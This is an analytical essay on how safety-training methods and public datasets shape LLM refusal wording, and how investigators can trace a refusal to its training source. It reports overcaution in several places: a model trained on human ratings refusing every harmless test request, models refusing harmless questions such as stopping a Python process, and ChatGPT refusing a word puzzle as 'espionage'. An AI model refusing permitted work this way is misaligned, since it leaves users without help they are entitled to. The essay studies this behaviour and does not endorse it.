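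OpenAI has published a method that directly rewards the style of GPT-4o's stock sentence. In Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, the ideal response to a request for criminal advice has a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply, with nothing added. Judgmental language is unacceptable. References to a policy and suggestions to seek professional help also count against the answer. (Requests involving self-harm have separate rules, which require an empathetic apology and gentle encouragement to seek help.)

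To turn these rules into a reward, a grader model reads each answer and estimates the probability that simple statements about it are true, such as "contains a short apology." The total reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ are mainly the grader's probabilities and $w_i$ are weights. Mu and colleagues fit the weights to sets of four answers, which for a harmful request are an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one harmful answer. For each pair in which answer $a$ should rank above answer $b$, the loss is

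$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,a)\bigr)$$

The loss is zero only when the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. If an ideal refusal scores 2.0 and a preachy one 1.6, the loss is 0.6, and training adjusts the weights to widen the gap.

"I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" meets all of these requirements, and adding an explanation could only lower the rule-based part of its score. This does not show that OpenAI trained GPT-4o with rule-based rewards, because the same experiments included a model trained on human ratings, and its raters had similar instructions. They were told to give a perfect short refusal 7 out of 7, a wordy one less, and a harmful answer 1. The table shows how often several medium-sized models gave an ideal short refusal to prompts that called for one.

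| Training | Ideal short refusals |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 0.0% |
| Human safety ratings | 93.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 76.7% |
| Outdated safety data | 0.0% |
| Outdated safety data plus rule-based rewards | 75.2% |
| Fine-tuning on ideal refusals, before reinforcement learning | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuning on ideal refusals, then reinforcement learning for helpfulness only | 0.0% |

Human ratings produced the style more often than the rules did, even though the test used the same statements as the rule-based reward. A single refusal in this style is about 1.2 times as likely under human ratings as under the rules (93.8/76.7), so an investigator who began with even odds would end at a 55% probability of human ratings. A large sample could distinguish a rate of 94% from one of 77%, but the rate can vary widely within one method. When the researchers set the rule weights by hand,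 the model gave ideal refusals 2.9% of the time, and multiplying the same weights by ten raised this to 67.5%.

Two runs used safety data without rules. The result was 93.8% for the run with data collected under the current instructions and zero for the run with outdated data. Both used a reward model trained on safety comparisons, but an investigator who tried to identify that method from the models' wording would have put them in different groups.

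The last two rows show that later training can erase a style. Fine-tuning on ideal refusals taught the model the style fairly well, but reinforcement learning that rewarded only helpfulness then removed it completely. If a finished model doesn't use a template, that is therefore weak evidence about whether its fine-tuning data contained it.

A list of stock refusals in a developer's files can also mislead. The first model trained on human ratings refused every harmless request in the test set, because too few of its training comparisons marked such refusals as bad answers. OpenAI fixed this by inserting refusals from a handwritten list of about 50 as the worse answers to harmless prompts. Anyone who found that list without its labels might think it was used to teach the model to refuse, when it was meant to discourage unnecessary refusals.

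Even a rule this specific doesn't determine the exact words. When asked for help with a bomb, the model trained on human ratings wrote "Sorry, but I can't help you with that," while the rule-based model wrote "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request." Both answers were ideal under the rules, so the choice between "sorry" and "my apologies" must have come from somewhere else, such as the example answers.

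### What the Model Spec adds

OpenAI also published a style rule for its products' refusals in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 wording, which says a refusal should usually be one sentence with a brief apology and a brief statement of inability. It should never be preachy and should avoid openings like "I regret to inform you."

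Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models against this and other published rules, using 20 prompts per rule and asking language models to judge whether each answer complied. GPT models did well on the refusal rule and most others did poorly. In one example, all the judges accepted GPT-4.1's short refusal and rejected those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Many of the Claude models' refusals were long and could seem judgmental. This is weak evidence about the quality of Anthropic's training, since Anthropic had asked for explanations and OpenAI for brevity.

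GPT-4.1 follows the published style, which is good evidence that OpenAI trained it to do so. Human ratings, rule-based rewards and example answers could each have taught it that style, so this evidence does not show how OpenAI trained it.

The comparison also has to use the right version, since OpenAI updates the document often. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) says that some categories of request "require refusal or safe completion," which gives the model an alternative to refusing outright. GPT-5.3 rarely apologises, so it does not fit the earlier rule, and an investigator who treated a brief apology as the mark of an OpenAI model would wrongly exclude it.

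### Reasoning about the policy before refusing

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches a model to think about written policies before it answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how the fine-tuning stage works. The developer adds the relevant policy to a prompt, tells a reasoning model to consult it, and saves the reasoning and the answer. Another model filters out unsafe answers. The developer then fine-tunes on the original prompt, without the policy, so the model has to recall the policy's content. Reinforcement learning follows.

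This stage resembles context distillation in Llama 2. In both cases the developer adds text to the prompt, saves what the model writes and trains it to write the same thing without the added text, but the resulting refusals look nothing alike. Llama 2's samples explain at length why a request is wrong. When o3 was asked how to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance, it reasoned about weapons, concluded that the policy disallowed an answer and replied only, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

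A small experiment outside OpenAI supports the same conclusion. *EASE* (2025) applied deliberative alignment and its own method to a small Qwen model, and the printed examples from the two versions contain nearly identical stock refusals. The starting model may explain this, since Qwen models already tended to say "I'm sorry, but I can't." The wording of the refusal doesn't show which of the two methods the model was trained with last.

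### Safe completions

OpenAI changed what it rewarded when it trained GPT-5. Under the earlier approach, a model earned its reward by correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues instead score every answer for safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$, both between 0 and 1, and multiply the scores:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Helpfulness includes clear reasons for a refusal and useful alternatives. With invented scores, a bare refusal might get $s=1$ and $h=0.1$, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the problem and suggests a safe alternative might get $s=1$ and $h=0.6$, for a reward of 0.6. Full instructions for a weapon would get a reward of 0, because $s=0$. If the reward depended only on refusing correctly, both refusals would score the same, and the model could settle on the shorter one.

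The fine-tuning examples also changed. They taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion (general guidance without the dangerous details), and a polite refusal with a brief reason and alternatives.

To test the approach, OpenAI trained two models similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training data were the same. Both models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each. A grader model labelled each answer safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. A bare refusal would typically get a 1.

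Safe-completion training raised the average helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts by more than one point, so the average was above 2, the score for answers that offer safety education or explain the risks. Safety on these prompts stayed about the same overall but declined slightly for requests about illegal activity. Safety improved on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear.

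People agreed with the grader on a further 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

The experiment is good evidence that this change in training makes refusals more informative. It did not count templates, so any effect on fixed wording has to be inferred from the helpfulness scores. The drop in bare refusals from GPT-4o to GPT-5 fits that inference, but the two models differ in many other ways. The reward formula has no term for apologies, and GPT-5's printed example of a safe completion begins with "Sorry," so the further fall in apologies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 must have some other cause.

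An informative refusal doesn't show that a model had safe-completion training either. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released before GPT-5, almost always gave reasons when it refused. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic had trained it to prefer more helpful answers that still followed policy, but with a different training signal. Constitutional AI, published in 2022, used yet another method to encourage refusals with explanations.

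### How the structure of the examples changes behaviour

Kim and Kim's experiments show how much wording can change while the training method stays the same. They trained some models on explanations with a stock sentence in front, some on explanations without it, and some on the stock sentence alone. They also compared explanations that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting, with ones that referred only to "this kind of behavior."

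The table gives the share of questions that each model answered on XSTest-Safe, one of their two sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Refusals in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
| Stock sentence, then explanation | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
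| Explanation that names the act | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% |
| Explanation in general terms | 66% | 69% | 60% | 60% |

Removing the stock sentence made every model much more willing to answer harmless questions. In Llama, moving the sentence from the beginning to the end of the refusal also raised compliance, from 39% to 60%. Cutting each explanation to its first sentence, about as long as a stock refusal, preserved most of the benefit, so the explanations' extra length does not account for the gap. The pattern also held in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 safety examples.

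Part of the effect comes from using a fixed opening, whatever its wording. When Kim and Kim began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the harmless questions, compared with 71% without the phrase. The phrase isn't a refusal, but in training it appeared only on answers to harmful requests, so the model could learn to associate it with such requests.

In some cases, the improvement came with a small increase in compliance with harmful requests. After training on stock sentences with explanations, Mistral complied with 1% and 0% of the requests in two harmful test sets. After training with explanations that named the act, it complied with 6% and 8%.

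An investigator who knows the training data can use these results to predict a model's behaviour. If the safety examples open with one fixed sentence, the model will probably refuse more harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. This prediction applies most directly to models fine-tuned without reinforcement learning, as Kim and Kim's were. Reinforcement learning can change both the wording of a refusal and the decision to refuse.

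### Do templates indicate crude safety training?

Li and colleagues suggest that templates may be a sign of cruder safety training, and some evidence supports this. Anthropic's early model could score well with a stock answer because it had learned little beyond recognising harmful requests. In Kim and Kim's experiments, models trained only on stock sentences were easier to trick with disguised requests than models trained only on explanations. Llama complied with 25% of the harmful requests in four such test sets after training on stock sentences, compared with 20% after training on explanations. For Mistral, the figures were 27% and 15%.

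But OpenAI's experiments produced the same refusal style from training done with very different levels of care. Human evaluators found that, of the largest models, the one trained on human ratings refused about 15% of harmless requests, while the rule-based one refused 3%. Both had learned to give short apologies without reasons. The rule-based model was trained using a detailed policy and a grader that checked each part of the answer, so its training is hard to call crude. The same is true of o3, which reasoned through a written policy before giving its stock reply.

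Meta's models are also hard to reconcile with the suggestion that templated refusals mean crude training. Llama 2 gave long explanations in 2023, and Llama 3.1 mostly gave bare refusals a year later. If the suggestion were right, Meta's methods would have become cruder in between. It seems more likely that Meta came to prefer short refusals, perhaps because users disliked the lectures.

A refusal template is best treated as a reason to test for crude training. Harmless questions that contain dangerous words will show whether the model is reacting to those words, and disguised harmful requests will show whether it recognises harm without them. If a model uses one stock sentence but does well on both tests, its developer probably wanted short refusals. A model that fails both probably had shallow safety training, whether or not the wording of its refusals varies.

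## Tracing a wording to a fine-tuning dataset

A refusal's wording reveals little about the training method, but it can sometimes help identify the training data. After Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety examples that opened with a stock refusal, they asked it how to blow up a house and how to blow up a balloon. Both replies began "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide information on how to". Someone who had only the finished model could search public datasets for those ten words. The search might well find the right dataset, but it would also find others that contain the same words, and most of the work would be determining which one was used.

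### Building and searching an index

An investigator starts by downloading public instruction and preference datasets and pulling out every refusal, recording the file, its version and the user's request. For preference data, the investigator also needs to record whether the refusal was the better or worse answer, because some lists of refusals, such as OpenAI's, were used only as worse answers.

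Exact search is fast even on enormous collections. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches a model's answers against its entire training data, which for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct comes to 4.6 trillion tokens. The index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase sit next to each other, so the software can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches, about 42 times for 4.6 trillion positions. For each starting point in an answer, the software finds the longest run of tokens that occurs anywhere in the data, then drops any run that lies inside a longer one. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

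The system keeps the runs that are least likely to occur by chance. It multiplies the overall frequencies of a run's tokens, and a low product means the run is long, contains unusual words, or both. Liu and colleagues found that this led to more relevant documents than keeping the longest runs. The same score would help with refusals, because it ranks "I can't help with that" far below a sentence of the same length that contains a rare word.

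Some of the system's settings are wrong for this job. It retrieves at most ten documents for each run, chosen at random if there are more, but an investigator needs to know whether a refusal occurs 12 times or 12,000. Fine-tuning and preference data make up only 0.03% of the tokens, so they need a separate index. Otherwise, web pages may fill all ten places.

Exact search fails when text has been slightly edited, and *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows how badly in a test on computer code.

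In that paper, OLMoTrace did best on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 points below a rival method's, because renamed variables had broken each long match into short, common pieces. Changing "can't" to "cannot" or adding "but" breaks up matches in a refusal the same way, so it makes sense to standardise contractions and punctuation before searching, and to search for several short pieces of the sentence as well as the whole.

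A search by meaning can find the variants that remain. *Cannot or Should Not?*, the 2024 study of refusals in public training data by von Recum and colleagues, used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The researchers began with refusals they had found by hand and with a language model. They averaged the embeddings of these examples, retrieved the texts closest to the average, and had a language model check the candidates. They then repeated the process with the enlarged set. This method needs no phrase list, but it can miss refusals that look nothing like the starting examples.

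Even a perfect match does not show where a model learned a sentence. A common refusal may appear in dozens of files, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating their matches as causes.

### What the public datasets contain

*Cannot or Should Not?* sorts 8,650 refusals into 16 categories. The categories cover things a model should not do, such as breaking the law or exposing private information, and things it cannot do, such as drawing a picture or describing events after its training data ends. GPT-4o suggested labels for each refusal, and one of eight people checked them. The table shows the main sources.

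| Dataset | Refusals collected |
|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 4,894 |
| OpenOrca | 1,315 |
| Natural Instructions | 1,182 |
| ShareGPT (English) | 884 |
| Alpaca | 120 |
| Dolly | 27 |

The search ran for a fixed number of rounds and took only the best candidates from each, so these counts are not refusal rates. It may have missed many refusals in OpenOrca. The table lists 1,315, but at Glass and Miron's ratio of 74 compliant answers to each failure, the dataset's 4.2 million answers would include about 56,000 failures, over 40 times as many. Their broad definition of failure accounts for part of the difference.

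The share of each kind of refusal is uncertain for a similar reason. The researchers judged that an unbiased breakdown would take more hand labelling than they could manage. Their collection leaned heavily toward a few common categories and had no requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. So if a suspect model refuses a question about nerve gas, an investigator may find the wording of the refusal in these datasets but is unlikely to find a matching request.

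Many of the refusals gave no reason, so annotators had to guess it from the request. Four people labelled a sample of 501 refusals, and all four chose the same single category for only 27% of them. The sample was deliberately varied, which made it harder to label than usual. The full collection contained several clusters of very similar refusals, and an investigator should expect to find templates there.

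Refusals that claim inability deserve as much attention as refusals of harmful requests, because they can contain more identifying details. A claim to know nothing after a particular month narrows the candidates to a few models, whereas almost any model might say "I'm sorry".

### How the refusals got there

In most of the widely reused datasets, the refusals came from an existing chatbot. ShareGPT was a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, including ChatGPT's refusals. Vicuna, an early open chat model, was trained on 70,000 of these conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M also records real conversations, so a developer who uses it trains on the refusals of the chatbots in them.

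Other datasets contain answers that developers requested in bulk. For WizardLM, the developers had ChatGPT rewrite the 52,000 Alpaca instructions over four rounds to make them more varied and difficult, and then answer them. One resulting instruction was to play a spy and hide a message in a list of quotations, and ChatGPT declined to help with "any illegal or unethical activities, including espionage." Hartford prints this example in *Uncensored Models* to show how ChatGPT's habits reached open models. The wording is a useful search term because it is odd to refuse a harmless word puzzle on the grounds of espionage.

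GPT models also wrote refusals for dedicated safety datasets. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, from which Kim and Kim took their 256 safety examples. Most of those answers consisted of a stock refusal and an explanation. Kim and Kim then had Llama-3.3-70B move the refusal to the front and make it concise. The refusal that a model learns can therefore differ from the one in the public dataset, and models from two companies may have shaped its wording.

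The Allen Institute publishes the safety data for its open models, which makes their refusals easier to trace. The safety examples in its Tülu 3 recipe, which OLMo 2 largely reused, came from three public datasets: CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. But anyone can train on the same examples. If another model's refusals match OLMo's data, its developer could have downloaded that data, used one of the public datasets in it, or collected answers from the same OpenAI models that supplied some of Olmo 3's.

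Tracing a wording to a contractor is harder. Scale AI, which sells labelled data and example answers, has had OpenAI, Google and Meta as customers, so several developers can share a supplier. They don't necessarily share refusals, because each customer can give its own instructions, as OpenAI did with its raters. To connect two models through a contractor, an investigator would need the writing guides or some of the delivered answers. Without them, independent invention explains a shared phrase about as well as a shared contractor does.

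### Refusals that developers deleted

Some developers removed the refusals before training. Hartford wanted a version of WizardLM without ChatGPT's restrictions, which he thought should be optional. He argued that a model learns from refusals in its training data when to refuse and how to word the refusal. He adapted a script others wrote for Vicuna's data and deleted the examples it flagged. He then trained a Llama base model on the rest, following the original procedure as closely as he could.

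The script removed far more than refusals. In May 2023, Willison compared the two files in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* and found that the script had removed 15,026 of the 70,000 examples, or 21%. It deleted every answer that contained a string from a long list, which included "I'm sorry," and "I cannot assist", but also "respectful", "morally" and "my purpose". In one deleted example, the instruction was to find the most frequent digit in a text, but the text was missing, and the answer apologised and asked for it. The shortened file has "unfiltered" in its name, so an investigator who relies on filenames could index the wrong version.

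A model trained on the shortened file should use the listed strings less often in all its answers, including harmless ones, because the script deleted both refusals and harmless answers that contained them. Refusals with unlisted wordings would have stayed in the file. If a suspect model resembles WizardLM in other ways, seldom uses "I'm sorry," and occasionally refuses in an unlisted wording, it was more likely trained on the shortened file than on the original.

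The Better Uncensored project cleaned a ShareGPT collection of about 90,000 conversations, using trained classifiers to detect refusals and moralising. A classifier can catch an unusual refusal and keep a harmless use of "respectful", so it should leave a less obvious gap in the model's vocabulary. Deletion was common enough that *Cannot or Should Not?* lists it among the reasons refusal data is scarce. An investigator who finds no template therefore has to consider whether someone removed it.

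### Weighing a match

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a finding supports a claim. It divides the probability of the evidence $E$ if the claim $H$ is true by its probability if the claim is false:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

Multiplying the claim's odds before the finding by this ratio gives its odds after the finding. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

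Suppose other evidence gives a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that a suspect model trained on the original WizardLM data. All the numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Finding | Probability if trained on it | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a common apology | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Produces the espionage line | 0.10 | 0.001 | 100 | 92% |
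| Never uses the common apology | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 3% |
| Never produces the espionage line | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 9% |

The common apology is very weak evidence that a model was trained on the dataset. A model trained on it would very probably use the apology, but so would most other models. The espionage line is strong evidence because other models are much less likely to produce it. Failing to find the line means little, since even a model trained on the dataset would usually not repeat it.

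Deletion changes the third row. Suppose the claim covers either version of the file, each equally likely, and that a model trained on the shortened version has a 90% chance of never using the apology. If the claim is true, the probability of a missing apology is then the average of 0.10 and 0.90, or 0.50. The ratio rises from 0.25 to 1.25, so the missing apology counts slightly in favour of the claim.

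The 0.001 for the espionage line is the hardest number to justify. An investigator could put the same prompts to 50 models known not to have trained on WizardLM. If none of them produced the line, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.06 at the usual 95% confidence level, which would reduce the ratio from 100 to 1.7. Showing that the rate is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 such models, far more than anyone is likely to test. The investigator therefore has to argue partly from how odd the sentence is, and should state that the estimate depends on this judgment.

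Searching for many lines at once makes a chance match more likely. If an investigator tests 500 rare lines, and an unrelated model has a 0.1% chance of producing each, the chance of at least one match is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or 39%. A model trained on the data would almost certainly produce at least one, so finding at least one match has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5. The number of matches is much more informative. With the same invented probabilities, a model trained on the data should produce about 50 of the lines, and an unrelated model should usually produce none or one.

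Those calculations treat the lines as independent, which they may not be. Someone may have copied part of WizardLM into another dataset, and a model trained on the copy could produce many of the same lines. The likelihood ratio between training on WizardLM and training on a copy of it stays close to 1 however many lines match. Only material found in one dataset but not the other can distinguish the two possibilities.

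### Editing the data and retraining

A match between a model and a dataset is a correlation. The best way to test for a cause is to change the data, train again and see whether the model changes. Wang, Dravid and colleagues did this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026) with Olmo-3-7B, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They studied mid-training, a late stage of next-token training that comes before fine-tuning. In Olmo's mid-training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the machine-written examples of step-by-step reasoning.

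The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mixture of 10 billion tokens. They trained one copy of the model on the original mixture and another on the edited one, using the same starting weights, data order and random seed for both. To test an opening, they gave the model the first few tokens of the answer and let it continue.

When the answer opened with "Chicken", the model trained on the original mixture solved 2.4% of MATH-500, a set of math problems. On one problem, it invented a different question about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited mixture solved 37.2% with the same opening, close to the 38.3% it solved with "Okay". On GSM8K, a set of simpler problems, the edit raised accuracy under "Chicken" from 2.2% to 60.6%. The model still used "chicken" for the bird in other contexts.

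Deleting "Okay" from the data cut the probability that the model would open with the word unprompted from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. But when the researchers supplied "Okay", the model still reasoned well, because it had learned to associate the word with good reasoning before mid-training. To break that association, they had to give the word a new use, so they put "Okay," in place of the "Question:" label in short question-and-answer documents. Accuracy under "Okay" then dropped to 0.2%, because the model wrote a new question instead of solving the given one.

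This is strong evidence that training data determines both how often a model uses an opening and what follows it. The researchers repeated the main result with 100 billion tokens and with another model, SmolLM3-3B. As an investigator would expect, reinforcement learning made an opening from the earlier data more common, raising the probability of "Okay" in Olmo from 0.14 to 0.65. The deletion result is another reason not to read much into a missing phrase when tracing refusals.

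However, Wang and colleagues' data edits concerned reasoning, not refusals. Kim and Kim's experiments are more relevant because they changed the stock sentence in safety examples and retrained. When Wang and colleagues studied refusals, they did not change the data but tested how different openings affect the Olmo base model. They collected eight answers to each request in XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones that sound similar, and used WildGuard to judge the answers.

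| Supplied opening | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "Okay," on the same line | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| "Okay" after a full stop and a blank line | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| "Sure," | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |

"I'm sorry" had the largest effect. With that opening, the model refused in all but 7 of about 1,600 answers to unsafe requests, and refused about nine in ten harmless ones, including a question about stopping a Python process. The text WildGuard classified included the supplied apology, which may have raised these figures somewhat.

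The effect of "Okay" depended on its placement. After a blank line, it led the model to think about the request before answering, as in the reasoning examples, while on the same line it often led straight to instructions. This result did not carry over to two Qwen3 base models, where "Okay" after a blank line made refusals of unsafe requests less common. The same opening can therefore have different effects in different models, as one would expect if its effect depends on the training data.

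Wang and colleagues also compared the model's internal states with its states on training documents. After "I'm sorry", the states moved closer to those for documents containing refusals. But both forms of "Okay" moved them closer to those for the reasoning examples, even though the two forms had very different refusal rates, so this comparison alone can't identify the source of a behaviour.

The row without an opening may matter most for tracing a template, because it shows that the base model refused over half of the unsafe requests before any fine-tuning. It declined all eight times it was asked how to commit a massacre, and one answer began "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." The researchers found 1,800 documents with refusal phrases in samples of Olmo's earlier training data. Someone who searched only the fine-tuning files would have missed these documents and could have attributed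 the sentence to the wrong dataset.

### Testing whether a developer used a particular corpus

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. Models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so the simplest tests compare the model's loss on the text before and after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{base}}(y) - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{tuned}}(y)$$

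Here NLL is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of the text $y$. A large $\Delta$ means fine-tuning made the text much more likely.

Stock refusals work poorly for this test because almost any safety training makes "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" more likely. Long, unusual answers from the dataset would work better, but the investigator would also need similar answers that the developer could not have used, to show how large $\Delta$ normally is. These comparison answers are hard to find once a dataset is public.

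These tests can also require a lot of access. *Refinement Provenance Inference* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of whether a developer trained on the original version of a known prompt or on one rewritten by a language model. The method needs the base model, the probability of each token in a reference answer and the scores of the top-ranked alternatives, none of which a consumer chat window provides. The investigator also fine-tunes a second model from the same base on data labeled as original or rewritten, to learn how to tell the two apart.

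In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) describe the power and reliability of after-the-fact membership tests as limited and contested. Their alternative needs only the model's answers, but the data owner has to prepare the documents before releasing them. The owner receives $K$ marks made of invisible characters, picks one at random and hides it in the documents. Each mark has a cue and a reply. Later, the owner gives the suspect model text containing the cue, checks whether its answer contains the reply, and repeats the test with the $K-1$ unused marks.

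If the developer never trained on the documents, the hidden mark has no advantage over the others, so the chance that it ranks among the top $k$ of $K$ marks is at most $k/K$. This limits the rate of false accusations. If there are 100 marks and the hidden one must rank first, the limit is 1%. The guarantee depends on choosing the mark at random. An investigator can't get it by comparing a line from an old dataset with 99 paraphrases, because the original may rank first just for being the most natural wording.

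Detection also depends on how many marked documents the developer used. Li, Eichler and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on sets of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles. With few marked documents, the models almost never produced the reply. On blog posts, the rate began to climb steeply at about 40 marked documents for Llama 2 and 60 for Mistral, and reached about 75% for both at 70. Repeated attempts help when the rate is low. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of producing the reply and the attempts are independent, the chance of never seeing the reply after $\lambda$ attempts on each of $X$ passages is $(1-p)^{\lambda X}$. With $p = 0.05$, three attempts on each of 30 passages would fail to produce it about 1% of the time.

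The method doesn't work for ShareGPT, WizardLM or any other dataset already released without marks. One-sentence refusals may also be too short to carry marks, since the experiments excluded documents under 200 words. The creator of a new safety dataset could apply the same principle with visible text by writing 100 equally natural refusals, publishing one chosen at random and keeping the other 99 secret for comparison. But a developer who deletes or rewrites refusals before training would remove that evidence too.

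## Ruling out wording picked up from the web

A model can also learn a refusal from ordinary web text, without its developer deliberately including it in the training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave this explanation in December 2023, after its chatbot Grok turned down a request by citing a competitor's rules.

### Grok and OpenAI's policy

Grok had been available to selected users for about a month when one of them, Jax Winterbourne, asked it to modify a piece of malware. Its reply included "I cannot fulfill that request, as it goes against OpenAI's use case policy." According to The Daily Dot (2023), Grok added that "we" could not help create malware and asked whether the user would like advice on protecting against it instead. When another user wanted to report a redundant answer, Grok gave OpenAI's support address.

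The Hindu reported that some users suspected xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI's code. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, denied this, saying that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had accidentally picked some up while training on a large amount of web data. He called the problem very rare and promised that future versions wouldn't have it.

The malware refusal is strong evidence that Grok's training data included text from or about OpenAI's chatbot. xAI staff are unlikely to have written a sample answer that enforces a rival's policy. The support address is weaker evidence, because a model could learn it from OpenAI's help pages without seeing a ChatGPT conversation. Neither answer shows whether xAI used OpenAI's code, since models learn refusals from text.

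Babuschkin did not say at which stage of training the text got in, and his explanation is much less innocent for some stages than for others. "Web data" could mean a general crawl used to train the base model, or it could mean ShareGPT, which a developer would use for fine-tuning precisely because ChatGPT wrote the answers. The rarity of the problem doesn't rule out deliberate training on ChatGPT's answers, because a company that did this would have good reason to delete the ones that mention OpenAI and would probably miss a few.

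Fine-tuning is another problem for the accidental explanation, because it comes after training on web text and usually makes the developer's own refusals dominant. If xAI had trained Grok on many refusals about malware, Grok should rarely have repeated a line from a web page. Either xAI used few such examples, or some of them already contained ChatGPT's wording. Only the first possibility fits Babuschkin's account, but the two screenshots are equally compatible with both.

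### How much chatbot text the web contained

Babuschkin's claim about the web can be checked against crawls from the time. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built its FineWeb dataset from 96 snapshots taken by Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive. In each snapshot, it measured how often seven expressions that ChatGPT uses frequently occurred, including "as a large language model", "delve" and "rich tapestry". The frequency stayed roughly constant until a snapshot from spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply.

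Of the seven expressions, chatbots use only "as a large language model" to describe themselves. People wrote "intertwined" and "dive into" long before ChatGPT, and Hugging Face cautions that a text containing one of the phrases doesn't necessarily come from a chatbot. The combined measure therefore shows that machine-written prose was spreading, but not how many refusals the crawls contained.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used a trained detector instead of a list of phrases to check a sample of 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. The table gives the share of pages that the detector flagged as written or substantially edited by AI.

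| Crawls from | .com | .org | .edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| First half of 2023 | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Second half of 2024 | 4.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| First half of 2026 | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% |

The first row predates ChatGPT, so most of that 1% is probably false alarms. Subtracting it leaves less than 2% of .com pages in the second half of 2023, so "full of ChatGPT outputs" is an exaggeration. But even 1% of Common Crawl's April 2024 snapshot, which had 2.7 billion pages, is 27 million pages. Most machine-written pages are presumably articles and advertising, and far fewer contain refusals, but a model may not need many examples to learn a phrase. The counts therefore show only that accidental contamination was possible when xAI trained Grok.

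Wording picked up from the web is a much better explanation for models trained today. In the July 2026 crawl, the detector flagged 10% of all pages and more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release, so it is unsurprising when a recent base model knows a famous ChatGPT phrase.

Machine-written text also carries chatbot phrases into datasets that have nothing to do with refusals. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) searched a benchmark used to test detectors of AI-written text and found leftover phrases from the chatbots that wrote the samples, including statements that the writer was only a language model. By far the most common leftover in text from Claude-instant, an early Anthropic model, was an opening such as "Here is", with 13,261 cases. ChatGPT's text had very few leftovers. The amount of boilerplate a developer picks up therefore depends on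 both how much machine-written text there is and which chatbot wrote it.

### Refusals from base models

If a phrase came from the web, the base model should already be able to produce it. Base models can learn to refuse from text written by people, so a refusal by a base model is not necessarily a sign of contamination.

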